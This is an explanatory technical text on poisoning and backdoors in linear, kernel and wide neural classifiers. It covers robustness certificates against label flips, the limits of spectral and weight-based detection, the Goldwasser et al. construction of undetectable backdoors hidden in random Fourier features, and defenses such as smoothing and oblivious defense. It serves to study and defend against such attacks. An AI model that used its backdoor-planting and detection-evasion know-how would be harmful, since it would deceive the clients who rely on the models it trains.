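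The resulting certificate is valid but not exact, because moving a training point changes all its kernel values together, while the program allows the worst value for each pair separately. When Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with actual attacks, the two were close for small changes but further apart for larger ones.

Both methods extend to very wide neural networks. Training an infinitely wide network with a regularised hinge loss is equivalent to training an SVM with the network's neural tangent kernel. With high probability, a finite network's outputs differ from the SVM's by an amount that shrinks roughly like (log w)/√w, where w is the width of the network's narrowest layer. The certificate is therefore less reliable for narrow networks.

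The main obstacle is the size of the training set, because every labelled point adds yes-or-no variables. The experiments focused on graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and often have few labels to learn from. Gosch and colleagues used 10 to 40 labelled items per class. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact method for label flips is practical only up to a few hundred labelled points.

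### Strong regularisation makes the exact answer easy

Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the integer program by regularising the SVM so strongly that every dual weight equals C, whatever the labels are. This happens if, for every training point i,

C · Σⱼ |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1.

No training point can then have a margin above 1, so every point gets the maximum weight, C, in the classifier. Since C = 1/(nλ), the condition requires λ to be at least the average similarity between each training point and the training set. For the RBF kernel, λ = 1 is always enough.

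The prediction for an input x becomes the sign of Σ yᵢk(xᵢ, x), a vote weighted by each training point's similarity to x. Flipping a label subtracts twice that point's contribution. The best attack therefore flips the labels with the largest contributions first, and the number of flips it needs gives the exact certificate. In the ten-point example, all the points contribute equally to the score at x = 1, so five flips bring the score to zero and a sixth reverses its sign.

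Sorting also works for a kernel ridge classifier with any λ, because its score is a sum of the labels with fixed coefficients. A two-class ridge classifier therefore has an exact certificate without added noise. This doesn't conflict with the NP-completeness result, which concerns all linear classifiers that might fit the altered labels rather than one known learner whose score is linear in the labels.

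On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some predictions of a single strongly regularised SVM against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set. The kernel came from a network without non-linear activations, so the model was essentially a linear classifier on features learned from unlabelled images. Such strong regularisation can reduce accuracy somewhat, though they found that the SVM remained competitive.

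They also combined exact certificates with voting. Suppose that each of the 17 models that voted for spam needs at least six label flips to change its vote. The attacker must change five votes, which takes at least 30 flips, so the certificate rises from 4 flips to 29. When the models need different numbers of flips, finding the fewest flips that would change the result is a version of the knapsack problem, which can be solved quickly here.

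With this method, ten kernel ridge classifiers on CIFAR-10 had a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 classifiers. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips for 12 classifiers and 82 for 1,200. Both comparisons used strong regularisation. When regularisation was weak, a few flips could change each model, so the exact certificates added little to the simple vote count. Using more classifiers then gave better protection.

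The larger ensembles of Levine and Feizi still have a higher median on CIFAR-10, 392 flips, even though it covers all test images and the newer median covers only those the model classifies correctly. The new result nevertheless shows that splitting the data into many parts can waste the robustness of a well-regularised model.

### Deleting points from a linear regression

In a linear regression, people often care more about the sign of a coefficient than about any one prediction. An auditor can test how fragile that sign is by finding the smallest number of data points whose deletion would reverse it.

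For a line through the origin, an auditor can easily find how few deletions would turn a positive slope negative. The slope has the same sign as Σxᵢyᵢ, so the auditor deletes the points with the largest values of xᵢyᵢ until the sum turns negative. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 points, ten contribute 5 each to the sum and the other 990 contribute −40 in total, with none above 5. The sum is +10, so the slope is positive, but deleting three of the ten points lowers the sum to −5 and makes the slope negative.

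With several features, deleting one point also changes how much the others matter. The auditor can use influence functions to choose a group of points, then delete them and refit the model. If the sign changes, this proves that deleting that many points can overturn the result. If it doesn't, deleting a different group of the same size might still change the sign. Refitting is important because influence functions usually underestimate the effect of removing a group, as Koh and colleagues found for logistic regression.

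A proof that deleting at most k points cannot reverse the sign would also be a certificate against poisoning. If an attacker added at most k points, deleting them leaves the clean data, which must therefore give the same sign. In the ten-point example with (4, −4) added, the slope is negative, but deleting that point makes it positive, so the result depends on a single observation. Someone still has to find out whether that observation is poison or a rare but genuine case.

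## Is a backdoor easier to detect in a linear or kernel model?

A defender who suspects a backdoor can look for it in the training set or in the trained model. Both searches are easier with a linear model, because each feature has a single weight and the training data determine all the weights. But whenever the clean data don't use every feature, an attacker can build a backdoor from the unused ones.

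### How much room a model has

A classifier with a backdoor follows the true rule on ordinary inputs and the attacker's rule on triggered ones. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a family of classifiers can fit both rules. They measure this by memorisation capacity, the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs that the family can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

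For linear classifiers on d features, the capacity is at least d − s if the clean inputs span only s dimensions. Suppose a spam filter counts 50,000 words but ordinary emails use only 10,000 of them. The capacity is then at least 40,000, and an attacker could simultaneously plant a separate backdoor on each unused word.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if the capacity, counting only sets that the attacker's triggers can reach, is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. They assume that some classifier in the family labels every clean input correctly, that a trigger never changes an input's true class, and that the learner minimizes training errors. They count an attack as successful only if the learner can fit all the training data, including the poison. The number of poisoned examples needed grows with the family's complexity but not with the amount of clean data, so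 the poisoned fraction can be tiny.

The capacity is zero for linear classifiers without an offset if the clean data fill a convex region and triggered inputs must stay inside it. For inputs spread evenly over a disc, turning the boundary by one degree changes the predicted label for one input in 180. Only the true boundary fits all the clean data, so a classifier that fits them cannot also learn a backdoor.

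A learner that tolerates errors can be backdoored even when the capacity is zero. In the example from Flynn and colleagues' theory, the clean data vary in every direction, yet 5% poison raised the trigger's success rate from 27.0% to 64.7%. Because the classes overlap, no classifier fits the data perfectly, and the learner fits some of the poison by making a few more errors on clean inputs.

A classifier with a flexible boundary can be open to a backdoor even when the clean data fill the whole space. Manoj and Blum show this for classifiers on a line segment whose labels can change more often along the segment than the true labels do. Two extra changes are enough to mislabel a single point. A narrow RBF kernel allows similar exceptions, so it is probably open to backdoors too, although Manoj and Blum did not analyse that case.

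### Training against the trigger

Suppose the learner knows which triggers the attacker might use, such as up to eight copies of a made-up word. It can then count a training example as correct only if the classifier gets it right under each of these triggers. Minimising errors in this stricter sense is called adversarial training. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, the learner either obtains a classifier that resists all of these triggers or finds that the error stays high, which shows that the training set is corrupt.

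Both outcomes can occur in the spam example. Suppose the attacker copies a spam message from the training set, adds the made-up word twice and labels the copy as legitimate. A filter that resists the trigger still classifies the copy as spam, which contradicts the label, and the learner detects the error. The poisoned email in the earlier example, by contrast, contained only the made-up word. A weight of 0.1 on that word is enough to classify the email as labelled, and adding the word eight times to a spam message then raises its score only from −3 to −2.2. The learner detects nothing suspicious, but the filter resists the trigger because it still classifies the message as spam.

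Training a classifier to withstand the worst possible trigger is much easier when the classifier is linear. Adding a vector of length at most ρ lowers an example's margin by at most ρ‖w‖, where w is the classifier's weight vector, so the learner can calculate the worst trigger directly. Checking whether any linear classifier gets every example right under every such trigger is a convex problem. If none does, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general.

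The guarantee depends on a correct list of triggers and on clean data that is easy enough to classify under all of them. In a small test on MNIST digits, Manoj and Blum found that the stricter training error rose with the share of poisoned data.

A learner who knows how widely separated the clean classes are can more simply check whether the weight vector is longer than expected. In the ten-point example, a weight of 1 gives every point a margin of 1, so the expected length is 1. If a second feature is zero in all the clean data, an attacker can take a point at x = −1, set its second feature to s and label it +1. To give all eleven points a margin of at least 1, the weight vector then needs a length of at least √(1 + 4/s²). For s = 1 this is 2.24, more than double the expected length. For s = 10 it is only 1.02, which is hard to notice, but a filter for long inputs would catch the poisoned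 point. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this check for triggers no longer than the distance between the clean data and the boundary.

They also prove that filtering out poison and learning to resist triggers are nearly the same problem. A filter is good enough if it keeps almost all the clean data and some classifier resists the triggers on nearly everything that remains. Adversarial training on the remaining data then gives a resistant classifier, if poison made up at most a third of the original set. Conversely, a method that learns a resistant classifier at a poisoning fraction of 2ε can be turned into a filter at a fraction of ε, for ε up to one sixth. This works because a resistant classifier gives a poisoned example its true class, so the learner can look for labels that disagree with the classifier's predictions.

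### Directions with too much variance

Spectral signatures, a defence from 2018, works without a list of triggers. Manoj and Blum describe the learner as estimating the mean and covariance of each class, then removing the points that lie furthest along directions of high variance. For a neural network, the method uses the features the network has computed, while for a linear classifier it can use the inputs directly. SEVER, described earlier, applies the same idea to gradients.

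Whether this works depends on the amount of poison and the strength of the trigger. If a fraction q of a class is poisoned, and the means of the poisoned and clean points are a distance D apart, the poison adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance along the line between the means. In the Flynn example, where the clean variance is 1 in every direction, roughly 9% of the examples labelled positive carry the trigger. The variance along that line is nearly 5 at a training strength of 6.4, the best choice for the attacker, but only 1.4 at a strength of 1.

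The example also has as many features as training points, so chance produces directions with a sample variance between 5 and 6. The strong trigger has a sample variance of about 7, which just stands out, while the weak one can't be distinguished from the noise. Choosing the weak trigger lowers the attacker's success rate by about 25 percentage points.

A single poisoned example is harder to find this way. A made-up word that appears twice in one email out of 1,000 adds about 0.004 to the variance, while an ordinary word that appears once in one of every 100 emails adds more than twice as much.

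### When a trigger looks like an honest feature

Genuine emails also contain words that appear nowhere else. Suppose the made-up word is really the name of a new customer, whose first message contains only that name. The training set would then be identical to the poisoned one. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that no method can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without information about the structure of the clean data. This applies to convex learners as much as to neural networks, because the backdoor and the natural feature produce the same training data.

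A defender therefore needs outside knowledge. Manoj and Blum assume the defender knows that certain changes never alter the true class. This assumption would be wrong if the change added a customer's name to an email, because an email that contains the name is more likely to be legitimate.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They use this assumption to derive a detection method with a theoretical guarantee, and they report that it works well in practice. A legitimate feature could also be the strongest, so someone would still need to examine the examples the method flags.

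### Reading the trained model

In a linear model, adding a trigger v changes the score by v·w, whatever the input. A defender can therefore calculate the worst trigger of a given size without knowing the attacker's trigger. If triggers can have length up to t, the worst one raises the score by t‖w‖. If they can change each feature by up to δ, the largest rise is δ times the sum of the absolute weights.

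This measures how exposed the model is, but not whether anyone planted the weakness. In the spam example, the made-up word has a weight of 0.5, so raising a message's score from −3 to zero with that word takes a change of length 6. If the clean weights have length 1, a change along them needs only length 3, so the ordinary weakness is larger than the planted one. An attacker may still prefer the made-up word because it leaves the rest of the message intact and requires no knowledge of the filter's other weights.

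A planted weight is easy to see when it sits on a few features, as the weight maps of poisoned digit classifiers showed, but much harder to see when it is spread over every feature. With 10,000 features and a clean weight vector of length 1, a typical weight is about 0.01, so a backdoor weight of 0.5 on one feature is 50 times larger. If the attacker spreads a change of the same length evenly over all the features, each weight changes by only 0.005, and nobody could detect this without a clean model for comparison.

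Trusted data can help detect spread-out triggers. With an L2 penalty, the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, so they can't have a component in a direction that no training input uses. If the weights have a component in a direction absent from a large trusted sample, it must come from some other training example. The check works however thinly the attacker spreads the trigger, but it would also flag legitimate features missing from the trusted sample, such as a new customer's name.

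Kernel classifiers are harder to inspect than linear ones because they generally have no fixed weight for each original feature. A defender can calculate how the score responds to each feature near a particular input, but the result varies between inputs. However, an SVM stores its support vectors, and any poisoned point that affects the trained model must be among them. This narrows the search, though perhaps not by much if the classes overlap and many clean points are support vectors too.

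Convexity helps more when the data are clean but the defender doesn't trust whoever trained the model. A client who sends data to an outside company can check the returned weights by computing the gradient of the training objective once. For a model with an L2 penalty of strength λ and no offset, the distance between the returned weights and the correct ones is at most the length of this gradient divided by λ. A neural network has no single correct set of weights to compare with.

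### A secret in the random features

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest trainer who can pass this check by running the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data and tampering only with the random numbers.

The algorithm uses random Fourier features, a common way to approximate an RBF kernel without comparing every pair of training points. It turns each input x into m features of the form

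φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a list of independent standard normal numbers and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. It then trains a linear classifier, without an offset, on these features. As m grows, the average of 2φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) approaches exp(−2π²‖x − x′‖²), which is an RBF kernel.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector v and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·v is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding v to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses the feature's sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 and gᵢ·v is 3.5, the feature changes from 0.81 to −0.81. When all the features change sign, so does the score, and the prediction flips unless the input is extremely close to the boundary.

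The flip doesn't depend on the linear classifier's weights, so retraining them on trusted data doesn't remove the backdoor. Neither does any method designed to make the linear classifier more robust.

Along the secret direction v, the vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers called Gaussian pancakes, while in all other directions they look like ordinary normal vectors. With 10,000 input features, one version of the construction uses a v that changes 100 of them and has length 20. The layers are then only a twentieth of a standard deviation apart, so the variance along v is almost exactly what it would be for features without a backdoor, and spectral methods that look for unusual variance find none. Anyone who knows v can see the layers at once, but a defender who doesn't know it has to search a huge number of possible directions.

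The proof that no efficient test works is a reduction. If a fast test could recognise backdoored models, one could determine whether a collection of vectors is normal or pancaked by using them as the gᵢ, training a classifier and applying the test. This would solve continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain standard lattice problems. The proof covers tests that use everything the client might have, including all the weights, the random vectors and the training data.

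This trainer controls more than a data poisoner, who only contributes examples and can't choose the vectors gᵢ. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably fail to produce an undetectable backdoor because of spectral defences.

The attack also doesn't work on an exact RBF kernel, which uses no random numbers. The true kernel is never negative and is almost zero for two points 20 apart, whereas the tampered features give x and x + v a similarity of about −1.

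Anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can subtract them to get the secret v, then use the backdoor or prove that it exists. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how long a search would take for a model of a given size. In the version with 10,000 features, the guarantee depends on a lattice problem in only about 100 dimensions.

A second construction in the same paper works with any classifier but hides the backdoor only from a client who can query the model but not inspect it. The trainer adds a program that checks part of the input for a valid digital signature and, if it finds one, returns whatever answer the attacker wants. A client who inspected the model expecting a plain list of linear weights would notice the extra program.

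### The lattice assumption after November 2026

The random-feature backdoor is undetectable if at least one of two standard lattice problems is too hard for a quantum computer to solve in polynomial time. A lattice is the set of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors, like the corners of floor tiles, but in many dimensions. The first problem is to estimate the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice, and the second is to find a full set of short independent vectors. In both cases, the answer may be off by a polynomial factor.

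In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods at very large sizes. A Slovak news report, Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, lists variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE among these problems. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes encryption more efficient.

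The backdoor relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, which need not have this symmetry, so the new algorithm doesn't undermine it. If anything, the other results slightly favour the attacker, because three further papers in the release increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026).

Cryptographers who reviewed the work expect the attack to improve soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Even if someone extended it to arbitrary lattices, the assumption would still formally hold, because the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial, but the backdoor would be less secure in practice. A practical attack is still a long way off. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced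 encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the backdoor paper, says the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

### What poisoned labels can't hide

The trainer's secret enters the model through the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't get the same kind of secrecy if the trigger rule enters only through the training labels. Such an attack uses labelled examples to train a model to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a working trigger detector. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't train the model to follow it either.

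The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, though, which are often available only after someone has discovered an attack. The theorem is therefore about reconstructing a backdoor rather than detecting one. It also requires the poisoned examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is tested, which excludes the images that Hayase and Oh optimised and the single-poison attack on SVMs, where the trigger can be much longer than the poison. Kaneko tested the theory on large language models. For a linear classifier with a fixed trigger vector, reconstruction can be as simple as subtracting an original input from its triggered version.

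### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who supplies the random vectors can defeat the random-feature attack without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest generating the vectors jointly on several servers, at least one of which is honest. The trainer must then prove that it used those vectors, which takes considerably more computation than training alone. If the client has enough computing power to train the linear classifier, drawing new random features and retraining is simpler.

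A defender can also add noise to each input when the model is in use. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to each, and averages the model's outputs, which lie between −1 and 1. For any model, the averages for two inputs a distance D apart differ by at most about 3.84D/σ. More noise gives more protection but can make the classifier less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues show that smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error if the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the d-dimensional inputs are spread evenly over a region. They warn that an attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger.

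Smoothing does little against the random-feature backdoor. Adding the secret vector to an input reverses the prediction at practically every point, including the noisy copies, so it also reverses their average. With a secret vector of length 20 and σ = 154, the averages with and without the vector can differ by at most 0.5, so both lie within 0.25 of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average still changes its answer. The defender could refuse to answer whenever the average is that close to zero, but every input's average is that close, so the classifier would never answer.

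*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) relies instead on properties of the true labels. The defense builds on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to a particular question can be computed from the answers to random ones. For example, if the true rule f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. To evaluate a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random, queries the model at x + r and at r, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

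If the input values wrap around like the hours on a clock, x + r is as random as r, so the attacker can't control what the model receives. A model that is wrong on 1% of random inputs then gives a wrong final answer at most 2% of the time, even if the attacker chose x. The defender doesn't need to see the weights or know whether the model has a backdoor. But the method works only if the true rule has a suitable structure that the defender knows, and no such structure is known for deciding which emails are spam.
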